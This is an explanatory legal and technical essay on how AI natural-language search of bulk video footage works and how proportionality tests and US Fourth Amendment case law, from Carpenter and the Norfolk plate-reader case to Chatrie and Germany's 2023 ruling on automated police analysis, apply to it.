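# Proportionality and AI Search of Bulk Video Footage

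## What natural-language video search does and what a proportionality test asks

Natural-language video search is software that finds moments in recorded or live video that match a description in ordinary words. A user types "white van with a ladder", and a few seconds later the software returns ranked stills or clips, each with its camera and time. Police departments, intelligence services and private companies use it, mostly on bulk footage, which records everyone who passes a camera, whether or not they are suspected of anything. Working versions have existed since about 2023.

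Proportionality is the principle courts in Europe and many other countries use to decide whether a public authority may limit a right. Roughly, the limit must serve a good enough aim and must not do more harm than good. A judge who applies the principle to a camera on a lamp post knows more or less what the camera does. It is harder to say what search software does, because an officer can search the same month of footage for a stolen van or for the faces of everyone who carried a placard, and can request either in a few seconds. Whether a test that weighs one measure at a time can govern such a tool depends a good deal on how the tool works.

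### How footage becomes searchable

A video file holds pixels and sound but no words for a search engine to match, so the software needs a way to connect a description to the images. Verkada, an American company that sells internet-connected security cameras, has described its method in more detail than most sellers.

A small program on the camera first finds the people and vehicles in the picture and cuts out an image of each one. Babak Behzad, a senior engineering manager at the company, said in the Stack Overflow podcast interview *Why build your own vector DB?* (2025) that his team began by feeding whole camera pictures to its AI model and lost most of the detail. The AI could identify a car's make, model and colour from a close crop, but might miss the car altogether in the full scene. Other designs use whole frames, such as *EVISTA* (2026), a research system for searching large video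 collections, which takes one frame per second from fixed traffic cameras.

A second model turns each cut-out into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image or a text so that similar contents have similar numbers. Verkada uses an open-source version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. Developers trained that version on about two billion captioned pictures, adjusting it until each picture's numbers were similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. As a result, a photograph of a man in a red jacket and the words "man in a red jacket" have similar numbers, although nobody defined a category for "red jacket".

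The embeddings go into an index, which the software searches instead of the video itself. Each embedding is labelled with its camera and time. According to Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search*, the company adds more than 800 million embeddings a day for over 31,000 organisations. *EVISTA* also stores a machine-written caption for each frame, any lettering in the picture, object labels and a transcript of speech. In all these designs the software builds the index before anybody asks a question, so it analyses every passer-by, whether or not they are wanted, and stores the results for later requests.

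A query is one request to the search system, in words or as an example image. The text half of the same model turns the typed words into an embedding as well, and the software compares it with the stored ones. *TraVEL* (2026), a paper on searching driving footage, gives the usual rule:

s(q, x) = f(q) · f(x)

Here q is the query, x is a stored video or image, f is the embedding model, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The model scales every list to length 1, so the score depends only on how closely their directions match, and a perfect match scores 1. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of several hundred, and "red jacket" had the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). A crop with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A crop with (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 and rank below it.

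The top-scoring crop may not show a red jacket. It is only the closest match in the archive, and some crop is always closest, even if nobody in a red jacket ever walked by. The software therefore needs a cut-off score. Behzad said engineers can use one fixed cut-off for face recognition. That doesn't work for free-text search, because detailed and vague queries produce quite different ranges of scores, so Verkada sets a new cut-off for each query. A low cut-off shows the officer more strangers, while a high one can miss the person she is looking for, so error rates matter to the legal argument.

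Some newer systems add a second model that watches the retrieved clips and writes an answer. *ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project at the chip company Qualcomm, cuts footage into clips that each follow one person and stores an embedding for every clip. It retrieves the three clips closest to the query and passes them to the second model, which replies with a sentence and a time. The whole process took 2.6 seconds, including half a second for retrieval, but the test videos averaged about six minutes, so this doesn't show how long it would take to search a city's archive. Verkada's engineers also promise results in seconds, and they get that speed partly by narrowing the search to the right hours and cameras before comparing anything.

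A user can search with a picture instead of typing a description. In Verkada's product, she can upload a photograph or click on a result and ask for more like it, and the software then searches with a weighted average of the picture's embedding and the text's. Park and colleagues built their system for questions such as "When did this person enter the building?" with a snapshot attached. Finding the same unnamed person again in footage from other cameras or times is called person re-identification. It needs no name or list of known faces, only a starting picture, and a search by description is a good way to get one.

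### From preset filters to free text

According to Verkada, its customers first searched video for motion and later filtered it by attributes such as clothing colour or vehicle type. Since May 2024 they have been able to type what they are looking for instead of choosing from predefined attributes.

The older tools could find only the things they had been trained on, and developers had to supply huge numbers of pictures of each one. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, contrasts them in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025) with models trained broadly on text as well as pictures. Such a model might pick out a zebra without having been trained on a photograph of one, because it has learned that a zebra is like a horse with stripes.

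In June 2026 the Financial Times' *New AI espionage powers trigger Putin camera scare*, which the Irish Times reprinted as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), described how intelligence services use the newer video search tools. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. The new ones accept almost any request in words. A user can ask for a bag passing between two men, for somebody who keeps changing clothes during the day, or for a vehicle that has fresh paint or keeps passing the same spot. The article's main example was Tehran, where Israeli intelligence used footage from Iran's traffic cameras to help establish the time and place of the meeting at which the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in February 2026. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), a post on his blog, the security technologist Bruce Schneier also identified as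 new that people can ask a machine questions about footage in ordinary language and get answers.

Claims about how well these systems work call for some caution. The reporters interviewed nearly a dozen people, most of them unnamed, and the most quotable claims come from vendors. A co-founder of Airis, whose product does this work, said that AI had cut it "from days to minutes". In Gaza, Israel's most sophisticated surveillance systems failed to find the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, and soldiers eventually killed him in what the Israeli military called a chance encounter. Some of the example searches also require more than comparing embeddings. No single crop shows that somebody has changed clothes three times since breakfast, so the software has to recognise the same person across a whole day of sightings and then compare what she wore.

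Still, replacing the menu with a text box matters legally. A fixed menu incidentally limited searches, because whoever wrote it decided what officers could look for, and a supervisor or a parliament could read it and remove an item. A text box has no such list, and Stanley gives the example that someone might type "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". A vendor can block certain words, but people can describe the same thing in many ways.

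### A month of footage from 500 cameras

A city with 500 cameras that keeps its recordings for 30 days would have 500 × 24 × 30 = 360,000 hours of video. An officer watching at normal speed for 1,700 hours a year would need about 212 years to see it all.

In practice, detectives skip to the relevant hours, speed up the playback and ignore cameras in the wrong part of town. But even at eight times normal speed, watching the full archive would take more than 26 officer-years, and no police force would commit that much time to finding a van.

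The same archive is modest in size for an index. Sampling every camera once per second, the rate *EVISTA* uses for traffic footage, produces about 1.3 billion frames, and Verkada takes in that many embeddings in under two days. In March 2025 Stanley estimated that running video through one of Google's general-purpose AI models cost roughly 10 cents per hour of footage. At that price, processing the whole archive would cost 36,000 dollars, well below one American officer's annual pay, and that cost is spread over every later search. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells number-plate cameras to police, has some 120,000 of them across the United States, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) describes Flock's language search as bringing up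 a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds.

The 212 years of viewing time acted as a safeguard, though nobody had enacted it. Someone who crossed a square could count on almost nobody ever looking at the recording, whether or not a rule restricted it, because watching the footage took too long. Natural-language search has removed that obstacle.

### Five queries

What the software can do with an archive varies a great deal from one query to the next, and so does what it reveals about people. Five examples cover most of the range:

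1. A white van with a ladder.
2. A person in a red jacket with a rucksack.
3. A man with a limp.
4. People carrying protest placards.
5. A still image of somebody, with the request "find this person again".

The van search is the least intrusive. It resembles Flock's sales example, "landscaping trailer with a ladder", which the ACLU quotes. The search describes a vehicle, and police can identify a person from it only through the number plate or further detective work.

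The search for the red jacket targets a person, but it relies on clothing she can take off. Many people in a busy city will be wearing red jackets and carrying rucksacks, so most of the people in the results will be uninvolved. Officers already run searches like this. 404 Media reported in *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* that police query logs include "person wearing orange vest and construction hat".

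A limp reveals more about the man than a jacket does, and it is harder to search for because it shows in movement, which an index of still images doesn't capture. In early 2025, Behzad said that a search for a person running does return many runners, because the model picks up on things like running clothes, but that his company advised customers not to rely on the search for actions. He also mentioned work on models that take in several frames. Indexes built from clips, as in *ForeSea*, at least include movement. A successful search for a limp sorts people by a bodily condition that may be an illness or an injury and, unlike a jacket, may stay with the man for life.

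In a search for people at a demonstration, the placards are easy to see, even in a still image. The request does not describe a suspect, so everyone at the demonstration is a correct result. Even a perfectly accurate search would produce a record of who turned out for a cause, so accuracy does not make the search harmless.

The last search starts from a still image of a person, and the officer may know nothing about them except what the picture shows. If re-identification works, she gets a record of where and when the person appeared on camera. If that record starts at the same front door each morning, she can soon learn the person's name. The picture can come from any of the other four searches, so an innocuous query may be the first step in a much more intrusive one.

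### The four questions

In Europe, the requirement of proportionality comes mainly from two texts. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. It lets a public authority interfere only in accordance with the law and only so far as is "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as public safety or the prevention of crime. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a Charter right to have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be proportionate. It applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. Judges developed the four-step test, which neither article sets out.

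In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*, a case about sanctions against Russia, Sales and Rose (2025) restated the British version of the test for the UK Supreme Court, taking it from Lord Sumption's judgment in *Bank Mellat*. A court considers whether the measure's objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right; whether the measure is rationally connected to that objective; whether a less intrusive measure could have achieved it; and whether, given all this and the severity of the consequences, the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. These four questions are usually called legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance. Sales and Rose warn in the same passage that the questions overlap in practice, because the same facts bear on more than one of them.

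In Bank Mellat, Lord Reed drew on a 1986 Canadian judgment, R v Oakes, to qualify the necessity question. As UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out, a less intrusive measure counts only if it would work "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". This qualification matters a great deal for video search, because there is nearly always a less intrusive alternative to searching the whole archive. An officer could watch the footage from three cameras for the relevant hour, which exposes fewer strangers but takes much longer. A court that treats even a short delay as unacceptable will find search software necessary almost every time.

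A town might put an ordinary street camera, without any such software, over a square where people get hurt on weekend nights. The aim is to prevent assaults and catch attackers, and few public cameras would fail the test for lack of a legitimate aim. Suitability is also easy to show, since the camera only has to help, for instance by showing who threw the first punch. Necessity is harder. The town has to explain why better lighting or a patrol would not do, why the camera runs on weekday mornings, why its view includes the flats opposite, and why it keeps footage for 30 days rather than seven. In the balance, the town can claim fewer assaults and more convictions, if its figures support that. The intrusion, which courts usually call an "interference", is for most people a few seconds of their day on a recording that nobody is likely to watch before the system overwrites it. With sensible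 limits on hours and storage, the camera probably passes.

If the town connects the recordings to a search index, the camera, the square and the 30-day retention period stay the same. But when the court weighs the balance, it can no longer assume that nobody is likely to watch the footage, because that assumption depended on how much effort watching took. Under necessity, the court also has to consider new, less intrusive options, such as allowing searches only for vehicles or limiting each search to one night. It becomes unclear which measure the court should assess. It could apply the four questions to the camera and its software together, to the software alone, or to each query. Only with the last approach would it judge the searches for the van and the placards separately.

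American courts instead begin by asking whether the police carried out a "search" at all, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". They then ask whether the search was reasonable, which generally requires a warrant. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police had obtained location records from Google for phones near a bank robbery. The US Supreme Court held that this was a search because people reasonably expect privacy in such records, even when the data covers only a short period. It left the lower court to decide whether the search was reasonable.

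The order of the questions matters because a slight intrusion still counts under Article 8, though with little weight, whereas under the Fourth Amendment police conduct that falls short of a "search" needs no justification. The Fourth Amendment outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether there was a search, and Chatrie does not settle that for video. The records there came from people's own phones, through a company, whereas police who query footage from their own street cameras already hold it, and it shows what anyone on the pavement could have seen. When the Court first protected phone location records, in Carpenter v. United States in 2018, it added that it was not calling into question conventional tools such as security cameras, which at the time mostly meant cameras whose recordings a person had to watch.

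## The view that searching lawfully recorded footage adds no new intrusion

Most American judges who have ruled on the question have held that police do not carry out a "search" when they query a database of street images. The cases so far mainly concern number-plate cameras. The reasoning doesn't depend on American law. If the only intrusion happens when a camera records somebody, a European court could apply the four proportionality questions to the recording and not to the later search. The argument is serious, although Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held the opposite for stored police data.

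### Why a query might add nothing

Everybody in a square can see a woman who crosses it in a red jacket, and she has no complaint if a police officer sees her and remembers her. A camera on a lamp post records roughly what he would have seen from the same spot. The police installed the camera lawfully and may watch what it recorded. An officer could watch all 30 days of footage, and in the United States he would generally not need a judge's permission. Search software finds only what the camera recorded, and it takes him to frames he would have reached anyway by watching. If the police may record the woman and watch the recording, they can hardly wrong her by finding her picture sooner.

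Holders of this view can also argue that an AI search may well expose fewer people to human eyes than the accepted method of watching the footage. An officer who plays back eight hours of tape to find a van watches hundreds of strangers go about their day, while one who types "white van with a ladder" looks at a few dozen stills. Supporters can add that a rule allowing slow searches but forbidding fast ones would protect privacy only by wasting police time, and that it would be odd for a constitution to require this.

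### From a radio beeper to plate readers

The fullest judicial statement of this view is *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), in which Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia traced the idea back to *United States v. Knotts* (1983). In *Knotts*, officers had put a radio beeper in a car to help them follow it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court's test for a search was, and still is, whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The Court found no search, because anyone who looked could have seen where the driver went, and a driver on public roads has "no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another".

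Lower courts applied the same reasoning to cameras. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and four other states, held in 2009 that state agents could film open fields because any passer-by could have seen the same things. In 2025 a federal judge in western Virginia found nothing wrong with two fixed cameras on poles that recorded when, and how often, a defendant visited his girlfriend's business.

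Plate readers, which photograph passing cars and store the number, time and place, have produced a larger group of cases. A federal court in New York reviewed them in September 2025 and found that "nearly every court" had refused to treat a query of a plate database as a search. The Virginia Court of Appeals agreed on 14 October 2025, in Commonwealth v. Church. Norfolk, the city in that case, then had 172 Flock cameras and kept their images for 30 days. The court concluded that the cameras were less intrusive than the phone records in Carpenter or the surveillance planes that Baltimore's police once used.

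### Norfolk's 176 cameras

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, two local drivers, sued the city and its police chief over the same network. By the time of the ruling, the network had 176 cameras, mostly at busy junctions, in shopping areas and near motorway slip roads. They covered only 75 places in a city of 66 square miles, because some junctions had as many as four. The cameras photographed nearly every vehicle that passed in one direction, day and night. Software read the plate and recorded the make, type, colour and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers. The city generally kept the images for 21 days. An officer could look up a full or partial plate, a set of vehicle features, or everything that one camera had photographed in a given period.

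In four and a half months the cameras photographed the two plaintiffs' cars about 475 and 325 times. That put them among the 5 per cent of vehicles the system matched most often, but it came to only two or three full plate matches a day. On days with more than one match, the matches were on average 45 to 50 minutes and 2.5 to 3.5 miles apart.

Judge Davis treated taking the photographs and querying them as separate steps. Schmidt and Arrington could sue over the photographs, because the cameras kept taking them. They could not sue over queries, because no officer had looked up their cars outside the lawsuit and they did not expect one to.

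He then ruled for the city on two alternative grounds. If the court considered only photographs that nobody had consulted, they revealed nothing about anyone's movements. Alternatively, he assumed in the plaintiffs' favour that he should ask what the database could reveal once an officer queried it. Even then, it revealed too little, because the cameras lost a car as soon as it left one of the 75 places and could not consistently show where trips began or ended, or where the driver stopped on the way. He pointed out that the police in Carpenter had obtained 101 locations a day, 30 to 50 times as many as in this case.

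The plaintiffs replied that officers could fill the gaps from other sources, such as doorbell cameras or a stakeout. The judge rejected this "jigsaw" theory, reasoning that the more work the police have to do to complete the route, the less of it the cameras have captured. He also gave some weight to a July 2025 Virginia statute that cut storage to 21 days, restricted queries to a few purposes such as investigating a suspected crime, and required audits. He thought limits that elected legislators had debated were some indication of what the public reasonably expects.

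He did not approve plate readers in general. In a footnote he wrote that in a city with cameras at corner after corner, the result might follow the justices who in 2012 would have treated satellite tracking of a car as a search. He could not say at what point such a network would become too intrusive, but for Norfolk his answer was "not today".

The footnote weakens the general argument considerably. If collecting public sightings could never add an intrusion, the number of cameras would be irrelevant, because the thousandth camera records scenes just as public as the first does. But Judge Davis thought the number mattered. Norfolk won because its network was sparse, and a city with denser cameras can't rely on that reason.

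The ruling also has little to do with free-text search, because the judge considered only the features that Norfolk had, not others that Flock might offer elsewhere. The Innocence Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), one of several that outside groups have filed in the appeal, quotes an example search from Flock's advertising, "red pickup with a dog in the bed".

Flock Safety makes the no-intrusion argument publicly, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome, since a warrant requirement would make its product slower to use. Its *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* argues that drivers on public roads expose their cars to view, and that an alert about a listed plate is not continuous following. It explains United States v. Jones, the 2012 satellite-tracking case, by the fact that officers had physically attached a device to the car. The Court did decide Jones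 on that ground, but five justices also thought the tracking itself intruded on privacy. On the day of the Norfolk decision, the company announced a "clear and definitive legal win" in *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026). The company did win, but "definitive" is hard to square with the judge's words "not today".

### What the pieces add up to

The main reply, which lawyers call the mosaic argument, is that many observations together can reveal things that no single one does. The best-known statement of it comes from a federal appeals court in Washington, in United States v. Maynard (2010). The judges wrote that someone who knows all of another person's travels can work out whether he goes to church every week, drinks heavily, cheats on his wife or is having medical treatment, "and not just one such fact about a person, but all such facts".

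Suppose a camera outside a clinic records the woman in the red jacket at ten past nine on a Tuesday. She might work there or be delivering a parcel. The camera records her at the same time on the next five Tuesdays, and another camera records her entering a pharmacy afterwards each time. An officer who has all twelve sightings can guess that she is a patient. Anyone in the street could have seen any one of these moments, but no bystander was there for all of them, so none of them could have made the officer's guess from what they saw.

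In Jones, five justices accepted that police can intrude on a driver's privacy by tracking a car for four weeks, even on public roads. The Supreme Court made similar reasoning law in Carpenter. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, phone-company records of the masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, including 127 days of records from one company. The Court held that obtaining even seven days of such records is a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements".

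The Court also answered the claim that technology only saves time. Before the digital age, it reasoned, following someone for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and people had come to expect that the police would not do it. On this account, the labour involved gave people much of their protection. The 212 years it would take to watch a city's archive protect passers-by in the same way.

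Phone companies had collected the records for legitimate business purposes, such as finding weak spots in their networks, but the Court still held that a search took place when police obtained them. So even in American law, the fact that a record was lawfully made does not guarantee that consulting it adds no new intrusion.

The weak point of the mosaic argument is that it has no clear threshold, and Judge Davis admitted that no fixed number of sightings marks the line. He also observed that police may lawfully put a camera on a pole near a church and learn who probably worships there, so learning one intimate fact is not by itself a search. The argument also fits some of the most worrying queries rather badly. For example, a search for people carrying protest placards needs only one picture of each person, so it doesn't involve the accumulation of sightings that the argument relies on.

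### Planes over Baltimore

The Fourth Circuit applied Carpenter to images in Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department (2021). A contractor had photographed about 90 per cent of the city from planes for an estimated twelve hours a day, and kept the pictures for 45 days. People appeared as blurred dots. The planes did not fly at night, and bad weather sometimes grounded them. The city had ended the programme by the time the full court heard the case, but it still held some of the data.

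A narrow majority held that consulting the pictures was a search, because officers could use other information to identify a dot as a particular person and then see where else that person had been. The majority accepted that people expect security cameras to film them on city streets, but reasoned that a database of everyone's outdoor movements over 45 days went beyond that expectation.

This is the closest precedent to searchable video. The planes recorded only what happened outdoors, in plain view, and they did so for the police. Baltimore still lost, so exposure to public view did not settle the matter. The ruling bound Judge Davis, who distinguished it by comparing coverage. He wrote that Norfolk's system was like laying a black sheet with 75 holes in it over every picture of Baltimore.

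### Chatrie and the two-hour record

The US Supreme Court's decision in Chatrie on 29 June 2026 made counting sightings harder to defend. The warrant in that case covered phones within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users. Officers narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google supplied those three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The data came from Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could reveal which floor of a building it was on.

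The government argued that two hours of such data were too little to count. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. She also rejected the idea that small intrusions are exempt, since an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the house. She reasoned that this applies all the more when officers pick their two hours from a database that holds everything, because the threat to privacy comes from their access to all of it, which she called "a virtual panopticon".

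To judge whether the search was reasonable, the Fourth Circuit must now decide whether, at each of the search's three stages, the warrant showed probable cause and described the search precisely enough. In the last two stages, officers chose which phones to examine more closely, and the warrant gave them very little guidance. The court can also reconsider whether prosecutors may use the evidence anyway because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the court has since scheduled argument.

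The four rulings involve very different amounts of data:

| Case | What police could look up | Locations per person per day | Where the record reached | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter (2018) | Phone-mast records | About 101 | Indoors and outdoors | Yes |
| Baltimore (2021) | Aerial photographs | Near-continuous while the planes flew | Outdoors only | Yes |
| Norfolk (January 2026) | Number-plate photographs | 2 to 3, for two frequently photographed drivers | 75 places on public roads | No |
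| Chatrie (June 2026) | Google location records | About 720 | Indoors and outdoors | Yes |

### Do camera images count like phone records?

Much of the reasoning in Chatrie fits bulk footage well. The archive already holds everyone who passed, so officers do not have to choose a suspect or a place in advance. Justice Kagan used a protest march as an example of a place police could examine after the event as if they had been watching all along. Querying footage of the march for people with placards would give an officer much the same list as searching phone records around it, but with faces instead of account names.

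Groups that disagree on many other issues made similar points about plate readers in the Norfolk appeal. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* explains that the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, object that the systems collect data on people whom nobody suspects and pool it in linked databases. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* says that officers can chart a person's movements across a city "in just a matter of keystrokes". The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* asks the court to judge the programme by what the technology can do. The brief was filed in April, two months before the Supreme Court took a similar approach to phones in Chatrie.

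On three points, however, a camera network differs from Google's records, and each gives the city something to work with.

Phone location data follows people into homes and doctors' surgeries, whereas a street camera stays in the street. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference when it explained that Knotts did not apply because the officers with the beeper had kept to public roads. This is the city's best argument, but it can't be the whole answer, because the five justices in Jones were discussing a car on public roads, and the Baltimore planes recorded nothing indoors. Public movements can have protection when the record of them is complete enough. Chatrie leaves open whether an incomplete record has any protection, since Justice Kagan's refusal to count hours concerned a database that covered everything, unlike a network of 75 places.

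The records also belonged, in a sense, to Chatrie. The majority protected Location History partly because users consult and edit it as a kind of diary. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, relied entirely on the argument that the data was Chatrie's property and police had gone through it. People don't edit police footage and couldn't plausibly call it a diary, so a future case about cameras would probably have to succeed without Gorsuch's vote. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepts Carpenter but dissented in Chatrie because she saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in "data about his public movements" that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed.

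Finally, a phone record concerns a single account, while a camera produces separate pictures that somebody has to connect. Number plates make that easy for cars. For pedestrians it takes re-identification software, and if the software connects different people, the result does not track anyone. If it works, though, it undermines the reasoning in the Norfolk case, where Judge Davis rejected the jigsaw theory because officers would have to fill the gaps by their own effort. An officer who clicks on a picture and asks for more of the same person leaves most of that effort to the software. In its brief, EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre in Washington, raises the related concern that police combine plate data with other data to infer who people are.

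Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, expected the majority's reasoning to extend to other cases. He warned that the warrant requirement "might soon come for all forms of digital surveillance", though dissenters are not the most reliable guides to what a majority meant.

### Courts since June 2026

Courts have so far disagreed about whether using Flock cameras is a search. In September a federal district court ruled that it is not, according to Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). In October Judge Sara Hill, in Oklahoma, ruled that it is. She excluded evidence because a deputy had looked up a car without a warrant and, she found, for no apparent reason except its California plate. In *Judge rules Flock cameras violate the Fourth Amendment*, Rowe (2026) reports her view that courts may need to reconsider how older precedents apply as surveillance technology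 advances.

Judge Bill Lewis, in Alabama, disagreed. In November he refused to exclude the results of another plate query, returning to the rule that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

Sanders reports that the Oklahoma deputy's query returned a month of data with more than fifty sightings across several states. That is roughly two a day, about the rate at which Norfolk's cameras matched Schmidt's and Arrington's plates. The Oklahoma sightings covered far more ground but were no more frequent, and the driver must have gone unrecorded for most of the month. A judge who asks whether the record captures the whole of somebody's movements will say no in both cases. But Judge Hill objected to "indiscriminate mass surveillance", and that objection doesn't depend on how much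 of any one driver's month the cameras caught.

Commentators read the trend differently because they emphasise different rulings. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, thinks recent federal and state cases suggest that warrantless use is unconstitutional. In October, Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) judged such challenges unlikely to succeed. The second assessment looks more reliable for trial courts, given how many earlier decisions favoured the police, but it is less reliable for appeal courts, which are free to reconsider the question in light of Chatrie.

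The Fourth Circuit had not ruled in the Norfolk appeal by early December 2026. WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) pointed out in July that the appeals judges will have guidance that Judge Davis did not have. They will also have their court's own Baltimore ruling, which already protects movements in public view. But they could rule for Schmidt and Arrington without saying much about typed queries, because the trial judge allowed the two drivers to challenge only the collection of images.

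United States v. Sturdivant, a case before the Sixth Circuit, raises the issue of queries more directly. Police used plate-reader data to track a suspect without a warrant. *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) describes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's request that the court require one. The trial judge had found too few sightings to catalogue the suspect's movements, with "considerable stretches of obscurity in between".

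## The view that the search must be justified separately from the recording

The American cases depend on how completely a record captures somebody's movements. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did not need to ask that in *Automated data analysis* (2023), a judgment on police software in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. It held that automated analysis of stored data intrudes on the rights of everyone whose data the software uses, even if police collected all of it lawfully. How strong a justification police need depends on what the analysis can reveal.

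The software linked police databases and did not involve street cameras, but the reasoning still matters for video because it concerns what happens when a machine does searches that people used to do.

### The Hesse platform

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program made by the American company Palantir, and called its version hessenDATA. A year later it gave the platform a legal basis. The government argued that police could miss warnings of serious crime because they kept their records in separate systems. It cited the murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, as a case in which information had not been shared.

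The platform drew automatically on three police databases. One of them, the case management system, holds complaints, investigation reports and notes on traffic accidents, so a person could end up on the platform by witnessing a crash. Police also added phone records, the contents of seized phones and messages between police stations. At the hearing in December 2022, the state's interior ministry said that nobody in the case files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone officers had recorded was involved in something.

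According to the ministry, the platform had 2,099 users, who used it in about 14,000 cases a year. They were trying to avert a danger in about 2,000 of those cases and relied on a broader power to take precautions against serious crime in the other 12,000. Hamburg had passed nearly the same law in 2019 but had never used it. The court reviewed only the precautionary power because it found the other complaints inadmissible.

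### Why purpose limitation was not enough

The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, which the court developed in 1983. It broadly lets people decide who uses their personal data and for what. Hesse could reply that its law covered only data police had obtained lawfully. German law also already had a rule for reusing such data, called purpose limitation.

Suppose police record a square to deal with assaults there. If the same force later uses the recording to investigate another assault, it stays within the original purpose and can generally follow up what it finds without showing a new danger or suspicion. Using the recording for a different purpose requires a law that permits the change. The court then asks whether police could lawfully collect the data again for the new purpose by similar means, and whether the data provides a specific lead.

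The judges thought these rules could fall short because they date from a time when people did most of the reading and linking. An officer may treat an old file as a lead, but she can open only so many files in a day, so purpose limitation never had to cap how much she could learn. Parliaments authorise automated analysis to remove that practical limit, and the judges accepted this as a legitimate aim. But they reasoned that without the limit, software can assemble profiles of someone's movements, behaviour and relationships that nobody could have put together by hand, and a rule about purposes does not address this.

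In Carpenter, the US Supreme Court made a similar observation about the cost of following people, but used it to decide whether a search had occurred, while the German judges used theirs to decide how much justification police needed.

Practice in Hesse gave them a further reason for doubt. Everyone at the hearing agreed that police were not giving their records the labels that purpose limitation requires. Without labels showing why police collected a record, the software can hardly limit its use to fit that purpose. The ministry also said that it routinely regarded all the data on the platform as suitable for every analysis.

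The judges answered the first three proportionality questions in a few sentences. They found that preventing serious crime more effectively is a legitimate aim, that the software helps achieve it, and that no milder method would work equally well. The outcome therefore depended on the final question, the balancing of interests.

### What makes an analysis severe

At the balancing stage, the court asked how severe the intrusion was and gave lawmakers a long list of factors that raise or lower the severity.

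The type and amount of data matter most. The intrusion grows as the law allows the search to cover more data, more sources and more people who have done nothing to attract police attention. Lawmakers can reduce it by excluding data from other agencies or social networks, setting deletion dates, leaving out biometric data or restricting file formats. The court named photographs, video and audio recordings as formats that could be restricted. The judges also objected that the Hesse platform took in victims and witnesses along with suspects, and this objection applies strongly to bulk footage because almost everyone in a month of street video is a bystander.

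The method of searching matters as well. The court regarded the mildest form as what it called rudimentary cross-checking, in which an officer enters a person's details and the computer looks for the same details in stored records. The intrusion becomes more serious as the search moves away from the facts of a particular case. An officer looking for a van that a witness described starts from a known fact, but if she asks the software to point out anything unusual, the suspicion comes from the software. The Financial Times described a search that comes close to this, a request for any vehicle that keeps passing the same spot.

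Free-text search falls somewhere between matching identical details and asking the software to find a suspect without any lead. The software ranks images by similarity, but an officer who types in a witness's words starts from evidence.

The court also considered what the results reveal about people. Analysis that only identifies dangerous places is generally a less serious intrusion. It is particularly intrusive to reconstruct someone's movements over a long period or to have software rate how dangerous a person is.

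Errors add to the severity, because a false lead can send officers to an innocent person's home. The risk of discrimination also adds to it, especially discrimination on the grounds listed in Article 3(3) of the German constitution, which include race, faith, political opinions and disability. The judges saw special dangers in self-learning systems, which refine their own search criteria or create new ones, because police, courts and the people affected may be unable to trace how such a system reached a result.

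It is unclear whether an embedding model is self-learning in this sense. The one in Verkada's product was trained before any customer used it, and a query doesn't normally change it. But nobody can easily explain why it scored one red jacket higher than another, and this kind of opacity was a large part of the court's worry. The answer matters because the court said that if police want to use automated analysis before there is an identifiable danger, the law must expressly rule out self-learning systems.

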